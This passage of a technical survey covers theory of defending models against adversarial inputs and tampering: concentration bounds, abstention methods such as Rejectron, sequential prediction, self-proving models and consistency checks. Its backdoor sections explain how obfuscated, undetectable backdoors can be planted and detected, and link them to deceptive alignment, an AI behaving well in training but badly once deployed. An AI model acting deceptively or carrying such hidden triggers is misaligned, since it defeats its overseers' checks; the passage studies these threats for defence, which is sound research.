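This result assumes that the classifier labels every point and that the images of a class are spread out. If some images are up to V times as likely as they would be under a uniform distribution, the share that can be safe is up to V times larger. With V = 1,000, at most 1.3 images in 10,000 are safe at a distance of 0.1. Once V exceeds about 7.4 million, the theorem no longer limits the share of safe images at that distance.

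For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Shafahi and colleagues similarly prove that at most a share U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of a class can be safe from L2 changes of size ε, where U is the class's highest probability density. If U = 1, which means the class is pure noise, less than 0.03% of it is safe at ε = 1. But if each of an image's 3,072 values can vary over only half its range, U is at least 2^3072, and the bound allows the whole class to be safe until ε reaches about 18. That is a large change, since two images of random noise are typically only 22.6 apart. Real classes are probably much more concentrated than this, so the theorem doesn't explain why a change too small to see can fool an image classifier.

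Having many pixels isn't enough to make a task vulnerable either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height doubles the L2 change needed to fool every classifier. The distances between the images also double, so the task is no harder. When they trained networks to resist attacks, the networks for enlarged digits were much more robust than those for CIFAR-10, although the two kinds of image had almost the same number of values. They think this is largely because CIFAR-10 images are more varied.

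Their definition also counts a change in the classifier's label as an attack even when the true label changes too. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, avoid this by measuring the distance to inputs the classifier gets wrong. They assume that the inputs come from a concentrated distribution and that the classifier already gets some of them wrong, say 1%. The points close to an error then make up more than half of the space, and nearly every other point is close to one of these points.

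On the 3,072-dimensional sphere, if a classifier errs on 1% of points, then 99% of points lie within about 0.084 of an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million increases that distance only to about 0.13. Lower error rates therefore give little protection when the inputs are this concentrated.

If an input has n independent parts, an attacker needs to change only about √n of them, up to a constant factor. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find such changes in polynomial time, so a defender can't rely on the changes being hard to find. But pixels in a photograph and words in a sentence are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated in the required sense. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that such arguments fail if natural images all lie in the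 middle of their class's region, far from the boundary between classes.

### How many parameters a smooth network needs

A robust network may exist but have to be very large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied networks that fit noisy training data. Suppose a network has p parameters of limited size, and its training set has n examples of d values each, drawn from a concentrated distribution. If the network fits the labels more closely than their noise would justify, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least on the order of √(nd/p). This bound omits logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the network fits the labels.

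A small Lipschitz constant therefore requires p to be roughly nd, although about n parameters can be enough to fit the labels alone. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 190 billion, nearly 100 times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt model. LipNeXt's constant is at most 1 by design, so if this estimate were right, the model would have to leave much of the noise in the labels unfitted.

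However, counting pixels probably overstates d, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. With d = 20, close to an estimate described below, ImageNet would need only about 26 million parameters. The bound is also only a minimum, so reaching that size may not be enough. LipNeXt, for example, improved with extra width but not with extra depth, although both add parameters.

### The inputs a network accepts with confidence

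*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a different geometric explanation. It considers the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. If this set extends in almost every direction, any image will be close to one in the set, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it.

To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the network's confidence that the image shows a cat, stopping once it passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the samples' principal directions. It equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others.

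The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for real images of one class. On ImageNet, the figures were over 130,000 and about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower participation ratios, and their classes were harder to reach from random noise. Even the most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250. Most samples looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer, the classes with the fewest dimensions.

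Salvatore and colleagues present the link to adversarial inputs as a hypothesis, supported by a correlation. They didn't reduce the dimension directly and check whether robustness improved. The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. Sampling starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. Samples from an easily fooled network therefore hardly move from the noise and keep nearly all of its dimensions.

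The researchers also model the set theoretically as an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises to 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 change possible within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The model therefore explains why more dimensions bring the set closer, but not why attacks can be nearly invisible.

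### When harm has no checkable definition

Most people accept the labels in an image classifier's test set, but for language models there is often no agreed label for a proof to certify. A parent and a poisoner can ask, in the same words, which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The harm depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer, so no function of the text alone can give the right verdict in both cases.

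The number of changed characters is an even worse guide to meaning than pixel distance. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a dosing instruction adds one character and could kill someone, yet a certificate for all one-character edits would require the same verdict on both doses. A complete paraphrase changes nearly every character but is as safe or dangerous as the original.

In practice, defenders instead certify the verdict of a filter or a judge model, as erase-and-check does. Some language tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer, as with formal proofs or multiple-choice questions with known answers. A defender can then measure how often a model's answers are correct when they agree. For open-ended requests, people have to judge each reply to measure this.

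### Whether small-radius certificates are worth having

Mangal and colleagues, in their paper on whether this kind of certification is still worthwhile, start from the objection that a distance budget describes no real attacker. The attacker it describes is too weak, because real attackers needn't keep their changes small, and also too strong, because it can set every pixel value exactly. Someone who uploads an image file can do that, but someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't. Mangal and colleagues also acknowledge that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few use certified defences.

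Proponents defend these certificates as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. A classifier whose answer changes when no pixel value moves by more than 1/255 is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. Since nobody can define similarity of meaning exactly, proponents consider distance between inputs a reasonable place to start. They also argue that robustness to small changes supports other kinds of robustness, and point to evidence that it can make larger systems, such as vehicles that steer by camera, provably safer.

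In the MNIST experiments, models trained for small-radius robustness became worse at noticing changes that mattered to people, which counts against treating such robustness as a foundation for everything else. Tramèr and colleagues go further and suggest that pursuing it "may be inherently futile" as a way to resist arbitrary adversarial inputs. There is still a case for it as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails at a radius where the true label can't change has a real defect, and a certificate proves that this defect is absent for the input it covers. But developers who train for a larger certified radius also need to check, with human labels, that the model still changes its answer when it should.

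## Answering only where all learned rules agree

A defender who may abstain doesn't need to define which changes preserve an input's meaning. The attacker may submit any input, and the defender must either answer correctly or decline. The proof compares all the rules consistent with the training data, rather than altered inputs, and the defender answers only on inputs where those rules agree.

### The rules that fit the data

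A hypothesis class is the set of rules a learning method can choose from, such as all the classifiers one network can represent with different weights. In this section, each rule labels every input positive or negative. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true rule, which gives every input its correct label.

If the family of rules under consideration contains the true rule, and the training labels are correct, then the true rule is one of the rules that fit the training data. So when all the fitting rules give a new input the same label, that label is correct. This holds however the attacker found the input, because the attacker can't remove the true rule from the family.

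The defender can check whether all the rules agree on a new input with two training runs, without listing the rules. One run adds the input as a positive example, and the other adds it as a negative example. If each run produces a rule that fits all its data, the two rules disagree about the input, and the defender abstains.

Suppose an alarm should sound whenever a temperature exceeds some unknown threshold. If the highest quiet reading in the data is 70 degrees and the lowest alarm reading is 72, the defender abstains between 70 and 72 and is certain everywhere else. With 1,000 random training readings, a new reading from the same source falls in the gap at most 0.2% of the time.

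Learning theorists measure the size of a class of rules by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the number of inputs in the largest set that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1, because they can label any single reading either way but can't label a lower reading positive and a higher one negative. Linear classifiers that take p numbers as input have VC dimension p + 1. Without an attacker, if a rule from a class of VC dimension d fits n random examples, its error rate is at most about d/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

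### A lock with a million codes

A small VC dimension doesn't guarantee that the rules that fit the data will agree. Suppose a lock has a million possible codes, and at most one of them opens it. The possible rules are the single-point sets and the empty set. This class has VC dimension 1, because it can label any one code either way but can't label two codes positive at once.

Suppose someone tries 1,000 random codes on a lock and none opens it. For every untried code, the rules "only this code works" and "no code works" both fit the data but disagree about that code. The defender therefore abstains on every untried code, and these make up at least 99.9% of honest inputs.

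Marinov and Fitzgerald, in their MIT lecture notes, sketch a proof that would rule this out. They claim that a number of examples polynomial in d/δ is enough to keep the abstention rate on honest inputs below δ. They argue that, with enough data, any two rules that agree on the training sample also agree on nearly all inputs. This is true of the lock, where two fitting rules differ on at most two codes in a million. But the defender searches for a disagreeing pair after seeing each input, and can find a different pair each time. Each pair causes almost no abstentions, but together they make the defender abstain on every untried code. Lowering the abstention rate to 1% would take about 4.6 million random tries, and that number grows with the number of codes even though the VC dimension stays at 1.

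No other method that judges inputs one at a time, without feedback, can protect the lock against arbitrary inputs. After 1,000 failures, the defender has no information about which untried code works. If the defender answers "doesn't open" for 95% of the untried codes, an attacker who knows the working code can submit it and get a wrong answer about 95% of the time. Answering "opens" instead would be wrong for almost every honest input.

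### Judging a whole batch

The lecture notes credit their theorem to *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), but in the original result the defender also has a batch of unlabelled test inputs to judge together. An attacker who wants many errors must put many bad inputs in the batch, where they can stand out as a group.

The defender first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. Then n new inputs arrive from the same source, and the attacker replaces as many of them as they like with anything they like. The attacker may know h, the true rule, all the data and the defender's algorithm. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

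1. Start by accepting every input.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on all the training examples and disagrees with h on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and use h to label the inputs that remain.

Step 2 takes one ordinary training run on an artificial data set. It contains the training examples with h's labels, each repeated n + 1 times, and the accepted test inputs with the opposite of h's labels. Because of the repetition, disagreeing with h on a single training example adds more errors than disagreeing with h on the whole test batch could remove.

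In the lock example, suppose h is "no code works". The rule "only this code works" disagrees with h on one code, so Rejectron abstains on an untried code only if that code makes up more than a share ε of the batch. If the attacker fills the batch with copies of the working code, the defender abstains on all of them. If the attacker uses too few copies to exceed that share, the errors stay below ε. With ε = 5%, the defender abstains on fewer than 20 of the million codes, so honest users are hardly affected.

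The general proof has the same two halves. Errors are limited because the true rule is a candidate for c. It fits the training data and disagrees with h exactly where h is wrong, so Rejectron can't stop while h is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch.

False abstentions are limited because each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The accepted region therefore depends on h and fewer than 1/ε other rules, and it always contains every training example. Honest test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so a region this simple is unlikely to contain all the training examples yet exclude many honest inputs. The defence in the lecture notes has no such limit on the number of rules, so it can abstain on nearly everything.

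With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron wrongly abstains on at most a share (2d/εn)·log₂(2n) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ) of the batch. Halving the permitted errors therefore roughly doubles the bound on false abstentions. Goldwasser and colleagues balance the two by setting both limits to

ε* = √((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ).

The next table shows how many labelled examples this formula requires at 99% confidence. The test batch must be equally large.

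| VC dimension | Examples for ε* = 10% | Examples for ε* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 390,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 million | 600 million |
| 1 million | 6.7 billion | 810 billion |

Reducing both rates tenfold takes more than 100 times as much data, whereas ordinary learning needs a little over ten times as much. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can do much better, and that both the training set and the test batch must grow.

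The guarantee also limits only the error rate. A rate of 1% allows 3,900 wrong answers in a batch of 390,000 inputs. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but the guarantee is little help against an attacker who needs only one harmful reply.

The researchers trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters. A simulated attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of it to the test set. SelectiveNet, a leading method for abstaining on single inputs, abstained on 24% of this test set, hardly more than the 21% for ordinary letters, and misclassified the planted images. A simplified relative of Rejectron trained a second model to tell training inputs from test inputs, and abstained on inputs that looked like test inputs rather than training inputs. With a suitable threshold, it had low error and rarely abstained on ordinary letters.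 This version was easy to run, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it used one round and a tuned threshold.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems can't wait for a batch of inputs. In another line of work, inputs arrive one by one, and the learner receives each correct label after responding. One example is a processor that predicts which branch a program will take, because running the program soon shows whether the prediction was correct.

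Li and colleagues' "knows what it knows" model forbids mistakes, so the learner must abstain whenever it is uncertain. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) that the learner may have to abstain as many times as there are possible inputs. For the lock, that means a million abstentions. If one mistake is allowed, the learner never has to abstain, because it can keep answering "doesn't open" until it is wrong once, which reveals the code.

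Allowing mistakes isn't enough for threshold rules when the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, because an attacker can force a mistake every time. The attacker submits the midpoint of the interval where the threshold might still lie. Whatever the learner answers, some threshold in that interval makes the answer wrong.

Goel and colleagues therefore score the learner on both mistakes and abstentions. Some inputs come from an honest source, and the attacker inserts any number of others between them. The labels are always correct. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input came from the honest source. The learner never finds out which inputs the attacker inserted.

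Thresholds are easy to learn if the learner knows the distribution of honest inputs. Suppose honest inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a million inputs will arrive. For an input inside the uncertain interval, the learner gives the answer that, if correct, would leave the larger part of the interval. A mistake therefore leaves at most half of it. After 20 mistakes, the interval is shorter than a millionth, and the learner abstains inside it from then on. On average, fewer than one honest input will land there.

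For a general class, we need to measure how much the remaining rules still disagree. Let ρ_k be the probability that these rules can label k random honest inputs in every possible way. Goel and colleagues reduced these probabilities one at a time, starting from k = d, and obtained a total error on the order of d² log T for T inputs. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) combines them into a single sum, Σβᵏρ_k, where a larger β permits more mistakes and fewer abstentions. The sum starts no higher than (1 + β)^d, never falls below 1, and shrinks by at least a quarter with every mistake, so the learner makes at most d·log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. With β = T = 1 million and d = 1, it makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two false abstentions.

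The guarantee is much weaker if the learner doesn't know the honest distribution. Yu and Blanchard (2026) proved in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that even for some classes of VC dimension 1, every learner faces an attacker who causes, on average over T inputs, at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 false abstentions, for any α between 0 and 1. With a million inputs and α = 1/2, this means about 31 mistakes or 500 false abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues' learner nearly matches this limit, making on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) false abstentions.

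That result assumes an attacker who chooses all the inserted inputs in advance. Real attackers can adapt to the learner's answers, and the known guarantees against adaptive attackers cover only classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. The bound for a linear classifier with p input numbers contains the factor p⁵ log⁵ T. At T = 1 million, log⁵ T alone is about 500,000, so the bound is useful only for much longer streams, unless the constants it omits are tiny.

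### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

The methods so far limit the amount of data needed, but finding the best-fitting rule can take too much computation even for simple classes. In testable learning with distribution shift, the defender has an easier task because it may reject an entire test set. If the defender accepts the set, the classifier must have low error on it. The defender must accept if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

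Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that an efficient method for accepting or rejecting a whole test set can be turned into an efficient method for deciding about each input separately, although the second task looks harder. The result needs no assumptions about the distributions. When a learner rejects a test set, it has found a difference between the test inputs and the training inputs. The proof turns this difference into a weak test for single inputs, then combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. The defender abstains in regions that contain almost only test inputs, gives any label in regions with so few test inputs that errors there don't matter, and uses an accepted classifier in the rest.

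The result also extends a hardness finding from *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), which showed that abstaining on individual inputs is equivalent to learning with one-sided noise. Learning with one-sided noise is easier than fitting arbitrary noisy labels, which Rejectron may have to do, but for basic classes it is still as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Klivans and colleagues conclude that rejecting whole test sets is just as hard, even for linear classifiers with a clear gap between the two labels.

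One way around this is to assume that the training inputs have a convenient distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an algorithm that learns linear classifiers from Gaussian training inputs in time polynomial in the dimension, for a fixed error rate. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) obtains efficient guarantees for networks with one hidden layer of smooth neurons, again under conditions on the training distribution. The other way is to let the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. Klivans and colleagues proved that this makes linear classifiers efficiently learnable for any training and test distributions.

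### Recognising a backdoor trigger

An attacker may also change the model instead of the inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. Knowing the trigger, the attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. The two functions must differ at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other inputs.

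The order of these moves matters. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger x*, then for the lock, f could be "only x* works" and f* could be "only some other random code works". In both cases, the defender would see a lock that opens for one random code and a random input that doesn't open it, so no test could do better than guessing. When the attacker must choose f first, f almost certainly rejects the trigger. f* then has to accept it, and a random input that opens the lock is very suspicious.

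For a general class, the defender tries to predict what the original function would have answered on the input x′. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function it received, learns a rule from this sample, and applies the rule to x′. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and reports a backdoor if the vote contradicts the received function's answer. The method is related to Levine and Feizi's vote among models trained on separate data.

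Each sample must contain many more than d examples, or the learned rule will often be wrong. It must also contain fewer than about 1/ε examples, or it will probably include inputs where f* differs from f. A sample can meet both conditions only when ε is much smaller than 1/d. With samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs and enough votes, the defender errs with probability at most about 15dε. For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, that is 0.15%. A backdoor that changes fewer answers is easier to defend against, because the attacker has fewer ways to make f* look like an ordinary member of the class.

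When ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can force the defender to guess. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label in every way, gives them random labels, and flips the label of the trigger. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender cannot detect it.

This result assumes the defender has unlimited computing power, and the general learning method it uses takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, which makes the whole defence efficient. Christiano and colleagues also found cases where defence is easier than learning, such as decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and return the label at the end of the path.

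For trees whose inputs are uniformly random bits, the defender only has to measure the length of the path that x′ takes. A fraction 2^−k of inputs follows any given path of k questions, so in a tree with 1,000 paths, fewer than one random input in a million takes a path of more than 30 questions. Suppose the trigger's path has k questions in f and k* in f*. The two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, and these make up at least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. If ε is 2^−60 and k is at most 30, k* must be at least 30. An unusually long path is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, and checking for one takes a single evaluation of the tree.

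General programs are hard to defend. The attacker can start with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, then change its answer on the trigger. The attacker hides this change with obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that conceals how a program works while preserving what it computes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing power could still succeed, because the change affects only one input in 2^n, where n is the input's length in bits.

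Their interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training but badly when it finds signs that training is over. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. The trigger need not be random in that case, and a defence that learns a new rule from the model's behaviour may repeat the process that produced the deception. They consider defences that examine how an answer was computed, like the path check, more promising, but have few examples of them. AISI lists as open the related question of whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

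In the game, the defender only has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger is a different task, which is possible for some functions because their answers are related in known ways.

### What realizability asks of a large network

None of these bounds depends on how far the attacker moves an input, so the defender needs no more data or computation when the attacker replaces a whole image than when they change one pixel. The data needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, and the computation needed depends on how hard it is to find rules that fit. A defender can therefore handle arbitrary inputs when the true rule is simple and belongs to a small known class, such as thresholds on one measurement.

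For a large network, realizability means that some setting of its weights gives the correct label on every input an attacker could submit, including inputs unlike the training data. A larger network makes this more plausible but also has a higher VC dimension, which for ReLU networks is at least roughly proportional to the number of parameters. With a VC dimension of 1 million, which is small for a modern network, Rejectron needs 6.7 billion labelled examples to limit errors and false abstentions to 10% each.

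Extra capacity makes it much rarer for all the rules that fit the training data to agree. Large image classifiers can fit even randomly assigned training labels. A network with that much capacity can usually fit its training data plus one more example with either label, so a defender who requires unanimity would abstain on nearly every new input. In practice, a defender could train a few networks and compare their answers, but would no longer have a proof of robustness. The true rule may not be among them, and networks trained on the same data often share mistakes.

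Small departures from realizability also weaken the guarantee considerably. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, both in training and in the test set, no defender can guarantee to keep both the error rate and the false abstention rate below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η = 1%. Researchers haven't settled what a defender should aim for in this case. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) argues for a stricter standard than the usual one, and shows that meeting it is at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels.

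The assumption can fail completely for a filter that judges whether prompts are harmful, because the right verdict may depend on who is asking, as with the question about household chemicals. Adding parameters can't fix this. The defender would have to give the filter more information about the user or restrict it to questions that can be answered from the text alone.

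## Using known relations between answers

For some functions, a defender can work out the answer to one input from the answers to others. If an attacker may have made the model fail on a particular input, the defender can run the model on other inputs instead. The model only needs to be right on most inputs, and the defender doesn't need to know which ones.

### Correcting a linear function

Suppose a program g should compute f(x), the last three digits of 7x. For x = 123 the right answer is 861, but an attacker has changed g to return 0 for that input. The defender picks a random number r from 0 to 999, say 500, and runs g on x + r = 623 and on r = 500. The program returns 361 and 500. Subtracting gives −139, and adding 1,000 to get back into range gives 861.

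This works because f is linear, here meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) when we keep only the last three digits. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced the method in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990).

Suppose g is wrong on a fraction δ of all inputs. For a random r, g(r) is wrong with probability δ. Whatever x is, x + r is also equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so g(x + r) is wrong with probability δ too. The probability that at least one of the two answers is wrong is therefore at most 2δ. If both are right, their difference is exactly f(x).

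The bound holds for every x, including one the attacker chose after studying g, as long as the attacker can't predict r. With δ = 0.05, each repetition with a fresh r errs at most 10% of the time. A majority vote over 15 repetitions, which takes 30 runs of g, errs at most about 3 times in 100,000. With 31 repetitions, it errs at most about 7 times in a billion. To make such votes fail regularly, the attacker would have to corrupt at least a quarter of all inputs, which a defender would easily notice.

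The defender can also test whether g is close to linear without knowing f, by picking random x and y and checking whether g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). Suppose this test fails for a fraction ε of pairs, and let h(x) be the most common value of g(x + y) − g(y) over all y. Wherever g(x) differs from h(x), the test fails for at least half of all y, so g and h differ on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs. A longer argument shows that h is linear whenever ε is below 2/9.

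If 300 random pairs all pass, the defender can be 95% confident that ε is below 1%, and therefore that g agrees with some linear function on at least 98% of inputs. But it may be the wrong linear function, since a program that computes 8x instead of 7x also passes every time. To rule this out, the defender needs some correct labels from another source. Two different linear functions agree on at most half of all inputs, so a wrong one would match 20 random labels less than once in a million tries.

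A similar method works when f is a polynomial of degree d and the arithmetic is modulo a large enough prime. The input x may now be a list of numbers. The defender picks a random list r and runs g on x + r, x + 2r and so on up to x + (d + 1)r. Along the line through these points, f is a polynomial in one variable, so its values at the d + 1 points determine its value at x. For degree 2, the formula is f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

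Each of these points is uniformly random on its own, so one repetition fails with probability at most (d + 1)δ. At degree 10 and δ = 5%, that bound is a useless 55%. At δ = 0.9%, the bound is again about 10%, and 15 repetitions take 165 runs. This is far less work than learning the function, since a polynomial of degree 10 in 100 variables has about 47 trillion coefficients.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

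Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply this idea to models from untrusted developers. They imagine a tax agency that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The developer has added a secret rule, so that a small change in how the address is written makes any return pass. Such a rule can be impossible to detect in practice, like the obfuscated backdoors described earlier.

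A backdoor rarely affects the model's answers on random inputs, so the defender computes each answer from those, without looking for the rule. Randomized smoothing wouldn't help, because it runs the model only near x, and a malicious developer can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with almost no effect on average accuracy.

The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with labelled examples. It also requires the true labels to be close to a known kind of function, which the defender usually has to assume. The attacker may choose the model and the input x, but not the true labels.

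Real inputs don't wrap around as three-digit numbers do. If they are points with n coordinates in a bounded region, x − r may lie outside it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore pick two random points on a line through x, each uniformly distributed over the region when taken alone. If the true function is linear, its values at these points determine its value at x. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the resulting estimates.

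Extending the line back to x amplifies small errors. Almost all the volume of a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1 is near its surface, so if x is the centre, both points are typically about 0.99 away from it but only about 0.01 apart. An error of 0.001 in the value at each point can then cause an error of about 0.2 at x.

The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the right one only if the model is accurate to within δ/20n on nearly all inputs. The defender needs no labelled examples for the correction itself, and the number of runs doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. However, the attacker can still choose where the answer falls within δ of the right value.

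A second version removes this systematic bias by comparing the model with labelled examples. It assumes that the attacker doesn't control the noise in those labels. Its error grows by a factor of n^0.9 instead of 20n. But with the paper's sample size, the inequality used to derive the n^0.9 factor holds only when n exceeds about 10^51.

For polynomials of degree d, the errors can grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d. For n = 10 coordinates and d = 2, this factor is about 41 million, so the model would have to be accurate to about 2 billionths for the corrected answer to be within 0.1. One repetition still takes only d + 1 runs.

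Some rapid growth is unavoidable if the defender has to recover the true value. For example, on the 100-dimensional unit ball, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball. A model that returns 0 everywhere is therefore almost perfectly accurate, but the defender can't tell from its answers that the value at the centre should be 1.

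Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this loss of accuracy for some functions of n bits, where each bit is written as +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of a subset of the bits. They consider functions whose weights are all either zero or at least τ in absolute value, which include shallow decision trees.

The defender runs the suspect model on chosen inputs and uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard method for finding parities with large weights. If the model and the ideal function each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² on the true labels, their weights differ by at most τ/3. Parities that belong in the function then have weight at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all others have at most τ/3, so a tampered model gives the same list of parities as an honest one. The defender re-estimates the weights from labelled examples, so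 the new model contains nothing the attacker chose.

The suspect model must be very accurate. For decision trees of depth 7 on 128 bits, it can be wrong on at most about one input in 590,000.

None of these methods helps when a function's answers are unrelated, as with the lock in the previous section. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for functions without structure, running the model helps the defender no more than a similar number of labelled examples would. They leave open whether broader families of functions that occur in real data have relations a defender could use.

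### Answers that come with a proof

A defender can also use the relation between an answer and its proof, if a program can check the proof. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to produce both.

Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the model can prove it by giving the numbers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the sum is right. Every common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so none can be larger than 6, and no proof can make a wrong answer pass.

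For other tasks, the checker may need to ask the model several rounds of questions, and may accept a wrong answer with some small probability. That probability stays small for every input and every model, even one with unlimited computing power whose developer knows the checker's code, so an attacker can do little except cause rejections. This guarantee does not cover how often the model can prove a right answer, which Amit and colleagues measure only on average.

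They trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning from the checker's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and some intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

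Even without an attacker, a user who accepts only proven answers would have to reject 4% of the best model's answers and nearly 40% of those from the model trained on proofs alone. Reinforcement learning helped but took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the version with intermediate steps.

Proofs of this kind exist for a wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. But finding the proof can take far more computation than checking it. Someone also has to define the correct answer exactly, write the checker and prove that it rejects wrong answers. Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task.

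*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses learned checkers instead of hand-written ones. This could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a checker, but an attacker may be able to fool a learned checker, as with any other model. Human checkers raise a similar problem because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the classical theory models the checker as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly.

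### Checking a language model against itself

Most questions that people ask language models have neither algebraic structure nor a proof that a program could check, but the answers still have to be consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this requirement to find mistakes in models whose answers people can't judge directly. The paper tests chess evaluation, forecasting and legal decisions.

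A chess engine should give equivalent positions the same value, but one engine gave opposite values to some pairs of equivalent positions. A sports record can only improve over time, but GPT-4's forecasts for some records went up and down. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. In each case, at least one answer must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the right one.

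A contradiction can also show the minimum size of an error. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, the two forecasts add up to 120%, so at least one of them is off by 10 percentage points or more. But the defender can't tell which one, so can't correct it.

Correction works for linear functions because each input is related to all the others, so the defender can use random inputs, where the model is usually right. Negation relates a forecasting question to only one other question, so an attacker who changes both answers can make them consistent but false. Both answers can also be wrong together because whatever causes an error on one question will often cause an error on the other.

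A model can even pass every check while being wrong throughout, like the program that computes 8x or the classifier that always returns the same label. Similarly, a judge who denies everyone bail passes the check that adding a felony never turns a denial into a grant. To catch such a model, the defender needs some answers known to be right, or a relation that the wrong answers violate.

### Training for consistency

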